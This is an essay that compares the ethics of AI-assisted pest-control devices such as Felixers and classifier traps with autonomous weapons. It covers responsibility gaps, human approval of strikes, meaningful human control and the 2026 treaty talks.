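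Philosophers have written a lot about killing animals and about leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, but little about the two together. *Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing* (2025) applies eight ethical frameworks to the question of when people may kill animals. Eggert, in *Autonomised harming*, examines what changes when people delegate decisions about whom to harm to self-driving cars and weapons. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher known for defending animals, and Tse Yip Fai, a researcher on AI and animals, report finding discussion of animals in only seven of more than 200 papers and books on AI and its ethics.

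One way to tell whether an objection is to the machine or to the killing is to imagine a snap trap or a shooter killing the same animal. If the objection applies equally to those deaths, it isn't about automation.

### The case for letting a device strike alone

Baits and snap traps kill animals without anyone approving each death. If managers may use them, it seems they may also use a device that kills fewer non-target animals and causes no more suffering. That reasoning is sound, but somebody has to check both conditions at each site. A Felixer probably meets them when it replaces a bait containing the same poison, because it keeps the poison away from most other animals. An AI trap with an open entrance may not meet them if it replaces a tunnel with a baffle that kept kiwi out.

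The comparison also leaves open whether the older methods were acceptable. Drivers have always hit animals, and Singer and Tse argue that people were wrong to ignore this. They also argue that once a car can detect and avoid animals, its maker has a new responsibility to use that ability. By the same reasoning, a company that could cheaply design its trap to lock when a kea approaches would need a good reason not to.

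*Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (Coghlan and Parker, 2023) counts such missed opportunities as a kind of harm and calls them "foregone benefits". *Robots in Agriculture* (Sparrow and Howard, 2020) suggests that robots may eventually do some tasks so much better than people that governments come under pressure to ban people from doing them. If traps that recognise species ever became clearly safer than plain ones, it would be up to the person setting a plain trap to justify that choice.

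A classifier doesn't get tired, bored or angry, so its error rate depends on the light and the animals, not on how long it has been working. But a faulty update could make every Felixer that receives it fire at bilbies, whereas a tired shooter's mistakes are limited to one night and one place. The machine's consistency is therefore an advantage only if somebody keeps checking for faults that many machines share.

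Defenders also point out that people still choose the target species and the place. People have long accepted this much delegation to animals. A terrier chasing rats picks its own victims, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Is it ethical to use wild animals to clean up our ecological* (2025) mentions vineyards that use trained falcons to protect grapes from birds. In Sweden, people release sterilised raccoon dogs with trackers, kill the other raccoon dogs they find, and send the tracked ones out again. This delegates only the search, as a camera that sends an alert does.

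Settlers in New Zealand delegated killing to animals in the 1880s, when they released stoats to control rabbits. The stoats also killed native birds, and nobody could recall them. A manager has far more control over a trap, because traps do not breed and the manager can switch one off, move it or change its target species. But choosing the species and place in advance still cannot allow for unforeseen facts about an individual animal.

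### Is anybody answerable for a wrong kill?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, developed the best-known version of this objection in "Killer Robots", a 2007 paper on military machines. As The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* summarises it, if a sophisticated AI causes harm, the programmers, the commanders and the machine may all lack moral responsibility for it, which would leave nobody to punish.

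This is much less plausible for a trap, because its owner can usually estimate how often it will go wrong. A manager who sets traps that will probably kill one kiwi a year chooses to accept that risk and should be able to defend the choice, even without choosing which kiwi dies. Sparrow seems to take a similar view of simpler machines, since he and Howard hold that people are responsible for the results of using robots on farms.

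Responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign when several people contributed to it. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser think it would be unfair to blame users for a design process they had no part in, and in some respects unfair to blame designers for how others use the product. Coghlan and Parker add that unclear responsibility is more harmful with neural networks, because even the programmers may not know why a network produced a particular answer. The best remedy is probably to divide responsibility beforehand. The manufacturer could be responsible for the classifier's error rate on a stated list of species, and the user for the device's location and settings.

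The reason to hold somebody answerable is also different when the victim is a wild animal. Somebody needs to investigate the mistake and prevent the next one, because a prosecution does nothing for a dead bilby. The law can require this even when nobody deserves punishment. If the victim is a pet, its owner may also deserve compensation.

*AI's Innate Bias Against Animals*, which Tse co-wrote for Nautilus in December 2025, describes a possible gap in the UK's Animal Welfare Act. Under the Act, a person commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to meet the needs of an animal in their care, but it may be unclear who that person would be on a farm run entirely by machines. For wildlife devices the gap is probably small, because somebody has to buy, load and place the machine.

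A different problem arises if a project runs out of money. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser ask whether people who put a robot into an ecosystem must maintain it indefinitely once the ecosystem depends on it. If Felixers are protecting newly released marsupials from cats and are then switched off, the cats could kill more native animals than the machines ever hit by mistake. Whoever releases the marsupials should therefore plan for the funding to end.

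### Does cheap killing lead to more killing?

Sparrow and Howard warn that farmers might use more pesticide if robots made it cheaper to apply, or choose more dangerous chemicals once no workers were nearby. Automation could similarly increase the killing of pest animals. If each kill costs less, an agency with a fixed budget can kill more animals, and it may start killing in places where it previously thought the benefit too small.

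Killing more animals now can still mean fewer deaths in total. Suppose an island has 100 cats, and rangers have to kill 40 a year just to stop the population growing. Over 20 years, they will kill 800. Removing every cat within a year might mean killing 150, including kittens born during the campaign. If cheaper killing makes eradication possible, it spares hundreds of cats as well as the animals they would have eaten.

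This reply works only where new animals cannot get in. In the partly fenced area at Sturt, new cats kept replacing those that the Felixers killed. In such a place the killing can go on indefinitely, and a cheap machine makes it easier to continue without checking whether it still protects native animals, so managers need to show that it does.

Software also makes it easier to add a new target. Trappers used to need a different trap or bait to kill a different species, but Multi-trap users choose from the species its classifier recognises. *Steps Toward an Ethics of Environmental Robotics* (Donhauser, van Wynsberghe and Bearden, 2020) notes that changing a robot's purpose raises new ethical concerns, and that researchers may not notice that the robot needs a new assessment.

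Coghlan and Parker describe the case of a great white shark that scientists had tagged for conservation research. In 2015, the Western Australian government used the tag's signals to identify the shark near a beach and ordered it killed. The scientists objected that nobody would have known the shark was there without the tag, and that there was no evidence it had threatened anyone. Agencies could be tempted to use networks of wildlife cameras in the same way. Requiring a new permit for each added species would at least make somebody justify the change of purpose.

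### Does distance dull moral attention?

Sparrow and Howard suggest that an organisation may tolerate more harm to animals when few people are there to see it. According to the Nautilus article, workers on factory farms occasionally see something they cannot bear and report it to an animal welfare group, but these reports may stop once machines do all the work. Coghlan and Parker write of "estrangement", in which people who no longer handle animals stop noticing what individual animals need.

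These authors write mostly about farms, where a worker may see the same animals every day for months. Pest controllers usually see much less. Someone who checks a snap trap sees a dead stoat, and someone who drops poison from a helicopter may never see a body. Replacing aerial poisoning with a Felixer would bring people closer to the killing, because the machine photographs each animal it fires at.

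Some of the people who run these machines look at animals more than they did before. People at Bluff Hill looked through trap pictures every day because the labels were unreliable, and the Felixer operators whom Reardon-Smith met reviewed their pictures for months. But they look because the software is flawed, and they will have less reason to as classifiers improve. Their distance from the animals will therefore grow just as the machines become good enough to use widely.

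A Felixer also photographs the cat while it is still healthy and walking past, so the pictures don't show it dying a few hours later. Someone who reviews only these pictures could easily come to think the method is painless.

Killing animals in person has drawbacks too. Many people find it distressing to shoot or club a trapped animal, and they may do it badly. There is little reason to make volunteers suffer just to keep the killing from feeling too easy. It would be better for the people who decide whether to continue a programme to watch some recordings of how animals die in it. Researchers could measure whether distance makes pest controllers more careless, for example by comparing how often teams with and without automated devices search for carcasses or report mistakes.

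### "Pest" as a software setting

Coghlan and Parker worry that AI can reinforce the way people already classify animals. If a system labels animals as food, tools or something disgusting, people may come to see those labels as facts. Coghlan and Parker call this an epistemic harm because it affects how people understand animals. Sparrow and two colleagues express a similar worry about farm AI in a line that Monash Lens' *What does the rise of AI in agriculture mean for the future* repeats: "the world is not data, plants and animals are not machines".

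The word "pest" combines a fact about an animal's species with a judgement that people should kill it. A classifier only identifies the species. The brushtail possum, for example, is a target in New Zealand but protected in Australia. The same software could recognise it correctly in both countries, but a person would have to set the device to kill possums in New Zealand and spare them in Australia.

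Oliver Bendel, who studies how to build moral rules into machines, has tried to make such choices explicit. Technology Networks' *Animal-Friendly Robots Now!* explains that Bendel's method uses annotated decision trees, in which the designer writes down the moral assumption behind each choice the machine makes. One of Bendel's designs is a robot vacuum cleaner that recognises ladybirds by their colour and stops until the insect has moved away. The owner can set it to spare ladybirds but vacuum up other species.

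The first three questions in a decision tree for a Felixer could be whether the animal is a cat, whether a collar tag is nearby, and whether the site allows firing at that time of year. Beside the second question, the designer might write that the owner's bond with a pet outweighs the benefit of killing one more cat, so anyone who disagreed would know exactly what to dispute. Designers can use Bendel's method to explain what the machine does once it has recognised a cat, though not how its neural network recognised it. The method also makes the category easier to change than a shooter's habits would be.

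Even with explicit rules, a species label doesn't show how an individual animal behaves. One cat may hunt threatened mammals every night while another lives on rabbits, and the classifier gives both the same label. A shooter usually can't tell them apart either, so this is mainly an objection to killing animals by category.

### What could a person notice?

The most practical argument for human approval is that a person might notice a collar, an injury, signs of dependent young, or something that nobody thought to program the machine to detect. But this helps only if the person has time to look, the picture shows the relevant detail, and the information would change what happens next. An injured feral cat, for example, would probably die anyway, though a person could make its death quicker.

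The argument can be written as a comparison. Let q be the share of strikes that would hit an animal somebody ought to spare, and d the chance that a person would notice and stop the strike. If H is the harm avoided each time and C is the average cost of a check, including missed targets, then approval is worth having when

q × d × H > C

Around Dryandra Woodland, pets made up about 3% of the cat passes that the Felixers recognised. If a person could identify two-thirds of those pets, checking would spare about one pet for every 50 proposed strikes. Suppose instead that a trap in a remote forest with no pets hits a native bird once in 1,000 strikes, and that a person would catch nine in ten of those mistakes. It would take about 1,100 checks to save one bird. A person's approval is therefore worth far more beside a farmhouse than deep in a forest, even with the same machine.

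It is easy to overestimate d, because people who receive many alerts can stop looking carefully. Poor pictures may also keep d low, since few taken at night would show whether a cat is nursing kittens.

Killing a mother can also kill her dependent young, a problem that usually gets too little attention. If a female cat raises two litters a year, and each depends on her for eight weeks, she has dependent kittens for about 30% of the year. A machine that runs all year will therefore regularly kill nursing mothers and leave their kittens to starve. A trap that kills a possum may leave a joey alive in the pouch, and if the trap is serviced only every six months, nobody will find the joey in time. Managers can reduce this suffering by not running the devices during the main breeding season, which doesn't require a person to watch each animal.

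### One cat, four methods

Suppose a female cat walks along a creek near a farm at two in the morning. She looks feral, but she is a microchipped pet who has lost her collar and is nursing kittens in a shed. The table compares four ways she might encounter pest control. The remotely confirmed trap is a cat cage that works like the phone-operated pig traps.

| | 1080 bait | Felixer | Remotely confirmed cage | Shooter |
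|---|---|---|---|---|
| What singles out this cat | She eats the bait | Classifier identifies a cat | Operator sees a cat | Shooter sees a cat |
| Can anyone find the microchip in time? | No | No | Yes, by scanning her in the cage | No |
| Can anyone see that she is nursing? | No | Very unlikely | Possibly, at the cage | Unlikely at night |
| How she would die | Poisoning over hours | Poisoning over hours | Gunshot after confinement | Gunshot, with some risk of wounding |
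| If a native animal came first | It might eat the bait | Usually no firing | Operator would leave the cage open | Shooter would usually hold fire |

The cage is the only method likely to save the cat, and only because somebody later scans her for a microchip. On camera she looks like any other cat, so even a careful operator would press the button to close the gate. A cage with an ordinary trigger would protect her just as well. If the button operated a kill trap instead, she would die with a person's approval.

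For this cat, reversible capture matters more than human approval. The shooter is a conscientious human in the loop but has no more chance of finding her microchip than the Felixer does. If she were wearing a Bluetooth tag, the Felixer might not fire, while the shooter, looking through a thermal scope from a distance, might still shoot her.

The result is different if the animal at the creek is a bilby. The operator and the shooter can both recognise it and leave it alone. The Felixer will usually not fire, but the bilby is safe from the bait only if it doesn't eat it or can tolerate the poison. A person's judgement does help here, because the picture shows which species the animal is.

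Comparing the same animal's fate across methods also helps sort the objections.

| Objection | Also applies to a bait? | Also applies to a shooter? | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal should not die at all | Yes | Yes | Killing |
| It dies slowly | Yes | Only if wounded | The poison |
| Nobody checks for an owner or young | Yes | Partly | Killing without a close look |
| Nobody can explain why it was chosen | No | No | The classifier |
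| One fault affects many machines | No | No | Shared software |
| An update changes what it kills | No | No | Shared software |

Most of the familiar complaints about these devices would still apply if a person or a bait did the killing. The last three rows are exceptions, and requiring a person to approve each strike is only one possible way to address them. Keeping records of each software version and testing updates would address the last two more directly. A person approving strikes might catch some of the resulting mistakes, but might not realise that hundreds of other machines were making them too.

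Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser worry more about machines that learn from their surroundings and "no longer need humans in the loop for decision-making". They are thinking of future robots that combine living organisms with computers. At Sturt, the Felixers' software changed when the manufacturer issued an update, so people still controlled each change. A trap that retrained itself in the field would need much closer supervision, because the version killing animals a month later might not be the one that passed its safety test. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser do not choose between ethical theories, and they remain optimistic about environmental robots as long as designers and users develop good rules for them.

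### What utilitarian and rights-based views conclude

Utilitarians judge an action by how it affects the wellbeing of people and animals. On this view, a person's approval matters only if it prevents suffering or has some other good effect. Singer and Tse identify three ethical problems with drones that kill animals: human interests may conflict with the animals' interests, the drone may hit the wrong target, and some ways of killing are less humane. They do not list the absence of human approval as a separate problem.

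They have discussed a New Zealand company's plan for an autonomous drone that would find possums and drop poison to kill them. They want people to scrutinise such machines before their use becomes widespread. If killing is necessary, they think a drone that shoots should aim at the head, and one that uses poison should expose as few other animals to it as possible.

A utilitarian might well spend money on a better poison before paying for human approval. Suppose a Felixer kills 100 cats, three of them pets, and each takes several hours to die. Having a person approve each killing might save two of the pets, whereas a poison that worked in minutes would spare all 100 cats hours of possible distress. Trapping cats in cages and shooting them might be better still, if a night in a cage is less bad than the poisoning. But cages catch fewer cats for the same labour, and a utilitarian would also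 count the suffering of the native animals that the remaining cats kill.

The answer depends greatly on whether death itself harms an animal. Coghlan and Parker explain that some philosophers deny this because they think animals lack desires about the future, while others think death deprives an animal of the good experiences it would have had. If death itself is not a harm, killing an animal by mistake, quickly and painlessly, matters mainly for its effects on young, owners and threatened populations. If death is a serious harm, the number of deaths matters a great deal, and so it is much more worrying that people may kill more animals when killing is cheap.

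Coghlan and Parker's framework classifies harms without settling the dispute. It lists five kinds: intentional harm that society condemns, intentional harm that it accepts, direct accidents, indirect effects, and foregone benefits. They place smart traps and poison sprayers for feral animals in the second category. They consider the target's death and suffering as real a harm as a misidentified animal's, and killing one member of a social group can also distress the others. In their view, a harm is not necessarily wrong but must be justified, so even a device that killed only its intended targets would need justification.

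Rights-based views are usually stricter. Philosophers such as Tom Regan argue that animals have rights that people may not override just to produce a better overall result. If that is correct, poisoning a cat to protect a population of bilbies is wrong unless some special justification applies, and a person's approval is not such a justification. The machine makes matters worse mainly because it allows people to violate the rights of more animals.

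Someone who believes in animal rights might still allow killing to defend other animals, but it would then matter whether this particular cat was a threat. None of the four methods at the creek involves gathering evidence of that, since being a cat is enough to make an animal a target. Someone with this view therefore has a reason to reject the shooter's decision as well as the Felixer's.

Could a cat have a right to have a person, rather than a machine, decide whether to kill it? Eggert points out that our rules about when harm is permissible depend on rights and duties, which AI systems do not have. When the victims are human, many people link this problem to dignity. It is harder to say what a cat loses when a classifier selects it to be killed, because the cat cannot know or care how the choice was made.

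However, a human infant could not understand the difference between a machine's decision and a person's either, yet many people would be appalled if a machine decided whether an infant should die. Animal ethicists often argue that if something matters for humans with limited mental abilities, consistency requires that it also matter for animals with similar abilities. Anyone who thinks an infant is owed a human decision must therefore either extend some version of that claim to cats or explain why being human makes the difference. Someone who thinks an infant is owed only protection from harm can apply the same standard to cats, and need not object to a machine making the decision if that standard is met.

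Virtue ethicists focus on the person doing the killing. They ask what a compassionate and just person would do, and such a person would not kill carelessly or stop caring about the results. The objection about distance is strongest here because it does not depend on a person's attention changing the outcome. But approving every death is only one way to take that objection seriously. Parker and Coghlan, who combine several moral theories in their 2026 proposal, want the law to ensure that both developers and users show responsibility and care for animals. A manager who investigates every wrong strike and stops the machines when native animals start dying could meet that standard without approving any shots, while a shooter who fires at anything with a cat's outline would not.

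## How far does the comparison with autonomous weapons hold?

Philosophers and diplomats have debated autonomous weapons far more than automated devices that kill animals. Critics of wildlife devices can use many of the same arguments, but some depend on facts about people or war that do not apply to wildlife control.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts as autonomous any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, including landmines. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, uses a narrower definition. The weapon must be able to identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight. It must also be complex enough that people cannot be sure what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly.

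A snap trap is too simple for Sparrow's definition, because anyone can see why it went off. The older Felixers are a borderline case, because an operator cannot predict which animals they will fire at but can trace each firing to a pattern of broken beams. A trap with a neural network fits the definition better, since often nobody can explain why the network classified a songbird as a mouse.

### Who answers for the deaths

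Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen. If the machine learns from experience, they may also have been unable to predict the bombing, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. A commander is responsible for a shell that lands off target, but the more the machine itself chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer.

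Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to answer for what they do. This leaves a "responsibility gap", which matters because Sparrow thinks that an army fights justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes, and that otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin".

Sparrow's argument about responsibility for autonomous weapons does not carry over to today's wildlife devices. He accepts that if a weapon's autonomy means only that it sometimes hits the wrong target, it is like long-range artillery, and the officer who uses it is responsible. Current traps and Felixers are autonomous only in this sense. His argument also rests on a premise about what people owe human enemies, whom he contrasts with vermin. Extending it to stoats would require a separate argument that someone must answer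 for a stoat's death.

According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later divided the responsibility gap into four parts: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. For wildlife devices, the gap in public accountability is probably the largest, but governments could narrow it by requiring reports and evaluations, without requiring a person to approve each strike.

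Erich Riesen, a philosopher who defends autonomous weapons, denies that they create a responsibility gap. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, he proposes setting a tolerance level, such as a maximum share of non-combatants among the dead. He would hold the manufacturer responsible for a weapon that does not meet that level, and the operator responsible for using it in conditions it was not built for. If both did their jobs but the level was too lax, he would blame the body that set it.

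Wildlife managers already have something similar in the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions' 0.5% limit on a Felixer's mistakes. By Riesen's reasoning, if a Felixer within that limit killed many bilbies, the Centre would have to defend the limit. The scheme should work better for traps than for weapons, because managers can run a trap in photo-only mode at the site for months, while an army can't rehearse a war that way.

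Riesen's main argument for autonomous weapons is that a state should spare its soldiers unnecessary danger, trauma and guilt. Stoats don't threaten trappers' lives, but the point about guilt does apply to volunteers who hate killing trapped animals. Riesen adds that a machine can hold its fire in uncertain cases because it has no life to protect. A trap can do the same, though it may miss a catch as a result.

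### Civilians and pets

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Sparrow explains in the 2016 paper why this is hard for a machine. The machine has to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and then work out whether the person with the rifle is fighting, since in some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Even a correctly identified tank may not be a military target, because some old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on.

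Wildlife control devices and autonomous weapons share part of this problem. A camera can show that an animal is a cat or that a vehicle is a tank. Even a sharper camera would not settle whether the cat has an owner, which depends on its relationship with people, or whether a person is a combatant, which depends on what they are doing in a war.

Sparrow's partial solution also applies to wildlife control devices. An army can confine an autonomous weapon to an area where nearly everything that looks like a target is one, as with submarines in a war zone. The same condition holds for a Felixer on an island without pets, but not in a farmyard full of cats kept to catch rats.

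But people have different reasons for sparing civilians and pets. Civilians are protected because they take no part in the fighting. A pet cat may kill as many birds as a feral one, but people spare it largely for its owner's sake.

The acceptable error rate also differs. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours autonomous weapons, thinks they need only do better than human soldiers. Sparrow replies that the standard is arguably perfection when innocent lives are at stake. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others kill three. Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, sees a double standard in such objections, because human moral judgement is inconsistent and soldiers seldom kill for the right reasons.

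Wildlife managers mostly reason as Arkin does. They accept some kea deaths from 1080 because the poison saves many more kea nests from predators. But nobody could defend killing civilians by arguing that more civilians would be born afterwards. Most people apparently accept a kind of trade for kea that they reject for humans, though someone who believes in animal rights would reject it for both.

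### Surrender and proportionality

The law of war also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A machine may be unable to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. This objection has no real counterpart in pest control, because a feral cat cannot surrender by agreeing to stop hunting, and an injury can be a reason to kill it quickly.

The closest equivalent to surrender in wildlife control is the Felixer's Bluetooth collar tag, which signals the device not to fire. It resembles the "surrender beacons" Sparrow discusses, which soldiers would carry to signal to machines that they had stopped fighting, but the tag reflects the owner's wishes rather than the cat's.

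Proportionality does have a counterpart in wildlife control. An attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sparrow lists what an attacker has to consider, including whether other means are available and whether the chance will come again. A trapper weighs the same things when deciding how many native bird deaths to accept for each stoat killed, and the trap's confidence threshold implements that decision.

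The trapper makes this judgement in advance for every animal that will visit the trap, while a commander is supposed to make it for each attack. Deciding in advance is easier to defend for traps, because much the same animals pass every week and possums don't try to pass as protected species such as kea, whereas enemy soldiers do hide among civilians. Still, the trapper needs to revisit the judgement as stoats become rare.

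### Is it an insult to be killed by a machine?

In 2016 Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon might wrong the soldiers it killed even if it never hit the wrong person. The argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war people must treat an enemy as a person, who could recognise what they do as directed at him. When a machine picks the target, nobody seems to have that relationship with the person who dies.

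Sparrow then points out that if the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the dead soldier and the officer who launched it, as with a cruise missile, so the argument has to rely on convention. What counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings, as it does with the treatment of corpses, and a survey had found strong public hostility to robots that kill people. Sparrow admits that this foundation is weaker than critics would like, but considers it strong enough to justify a treaty. Arandjelović rejects it entirely and calls respect for life a leftover from theology.

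The ICRC similarly worries that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", in the words of one of its experts quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

Nagel's requirement is hard to apply to a cat, which cannot understand anyone's reasons for killing it, whether a ranger or a Felixer fires. The argument from convention is just as hard to apply, since people have trapped rats for centuries without considering it disrespectful to the rats.

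In both papers, Sparrow uses the way people treat vermin as the measure of disrespect. Someone who thinks animals are owed respect could object that if being killed like vermin is so terrible, people should not kill vermin that way either. The objection is fair, but it applies as much to snap traps and poison bait as to any device that uses a classifier.

### Landmines and unattended traps

An anti-personnel landmine is the military weapon most like an unattended trap. The victim sets it off, usually with nobody else there, and the person who laid it does not know who will die. Sparrow objected in 2007 that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who a mine kills. Few people object to snap traps, although nobody decides which rat they kill.

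Suppose engineers added a good classifier to both.

| | Anti-personnel mine | Unattended kill trap |
|---|---|---|
| Without a classifier | Kills soldiers, farmers and children alike | Kills whatever fits inside and touches the trigger |
| With a classifier | Could spare children and many unarmed adults | Could spare most other species |
| What the classifier could still miss | Armed civilians, soldiers who have surrendered | Pets, nursing mothers |
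| Objection that remains | A machine selects people to kill | People are killing pests |

Automated target recognition would address the most common practical complaint about traps, that they kill the wrong species. It would only partly address the complaint about mines, because the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a more accurate mine would still target people.

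Better recognition could also lead people to use both devices in more places. Managers could set selective traps where people keep pets, and an army might lay selective mines near a village. If the classifiers then failed, more pets or civilians would be at risk.

### What meaningful human control would require

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but the phrase has no agreed definition. United States policy instead requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

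The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes the most practical rules for this comparison. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. These limits could easily be applied to wildlife devices.

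| Limit | What it could mean for a trap or Felixer |
|---|---|
| Type of target | One named species, with a new permit to add another |
| Area | A mapped site with few or no pets |
| Duration | The device switches off if nobody services it by a set date |
| Situations | No firing during lambing or while dingoes have pups |
| Scale | The device stops after a set number of strikes until someone reviews the pictures |
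| Predictability | A photo-only test on site, repeated after each software update |

Some of these limits already exist. For example, the Australian regulator restricts the loading of cartridges, which caps the number of animals a Felixer can poison between visits.

None of the limits requires a person to approve each strike, so a device could operate with the human out of the loop and still be under meaningful human control in this sense. But the ICRC would allow this only for weapons that do not target people. Riesen gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which can search an area and attack military radars without supervision. Whether a Felixer belongs with the Harpy or with the weapons the ICRC would ban depends on whether killing a cat is morally more like destroying a radar or killing a person, which the law of war cannot settle.

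A machine could also act alone when its confidence is high and refer the decision to a person when it is low. Mongabay's *conservationists to send killer robots after destructive starfish* (2015) reported that COTSbot would message its base if its identification of a target was uncertain. In 2016 Sparrow doubted that this would work for weapons, because a machine that cannot reliably make hard ethical judgements cannot be trusted to detect which ones are hard. Wildlife classifiers have a simpler version of this problem, since an overconfident one will not refer a target to a person when it should.

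Sparrow also expected armies to abandon human approval under pressure from their rivals, because a weapon that waits for permission will lose to one that doesn't. Pest controllers have no such rivals and leave people out mainly to save labour, so a government could require human approval near houses, for example, and the only drawback would be a higher cost.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

The June 2026 ICRC paper describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". This is true of defensive systems. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the examples of the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which people can supervise but which react much faster than a person could. There is less evidence of machines selecting and killing people by themselves.

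One account concerns a Ukrainian test about two years earlier. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report that the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. According to ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), the test took place near Bakhmut and the claim comes from a Ukrainian weapons producer. The claim needs independent support because a producer has an interest in making it.

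Physical evidence supports the other account. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others and concluded that Russia lets AI choose the final target. However, Ukraine is a party to the war, and the deaths are not evidence that the software mistook civilians for soldiers, because the drone crashed before reaching its target.

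People still control the robots in some of the most striking attacks. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack north of Dobropillya in which human operators controlled the three aerial drones and two ground robots that killed five Russian soldiers.

The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported an August warning from the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously. If the Ukrainian producer's account is true, machines had already done so two years earlier.

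### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons in war. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

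The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Only then will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

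The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable because the experts now have a text to write, but any large military power can still block a binding result. Even a binding protocol would govern only weapons used in armed conflict, so it would not apply to a Felixer in a national park.

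### Could traps lead to weapons?

Wildlife devices and autonomous weapons share some technology. *Warfare* notes that civilian and military machines use very similar computer vision, trained on different data, so companies that improve consumer products also help weapons developers. In principle, someone could retrain a trap's classifier to recognise people.

No published evidence shows a weapon using technology developed for a wildlife device. Weapons makers have little reason to borrow it, because software that detects people is already widely available. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Russian drone in the July attack ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. This suggests that weapons makers can get what they need from the mass market.

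*Robot warriors*, a passage posted on a blog, makes the most direct claim of a link. It calls COTSbot one of the world's most advanced autonomous weapons systems and compares its release on the reef to crossing the Rubicon. That is a considerable exaggeration, since in 2007 Sparrow was already describing missiles that could choose their own targets.

Exposure to automated pest control might make people more accepting of autonomous weapons, though no study seems to have tested this. Someone who grows used to a machine choosing which cat to kill may find it less shocking when a machine chooses which soldier to kill. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, by a roboticist who campaigns against these weapons, argues that once armies have a new class of weapon, its use expands step by step, but that claim is about armies.

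The little indirect evidence available points the other way. Centuries of trapping did not prevent the public hostility to killer robots that Sparrow cites. New Zealand has been installing AI traps in its forests, yet it was one of the seven states that led the push in Geneva for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. One country's diplomacy is weak evidence about public attitudes, but it shows that a government can let machines select stoats to kill while opposing their use to select people.
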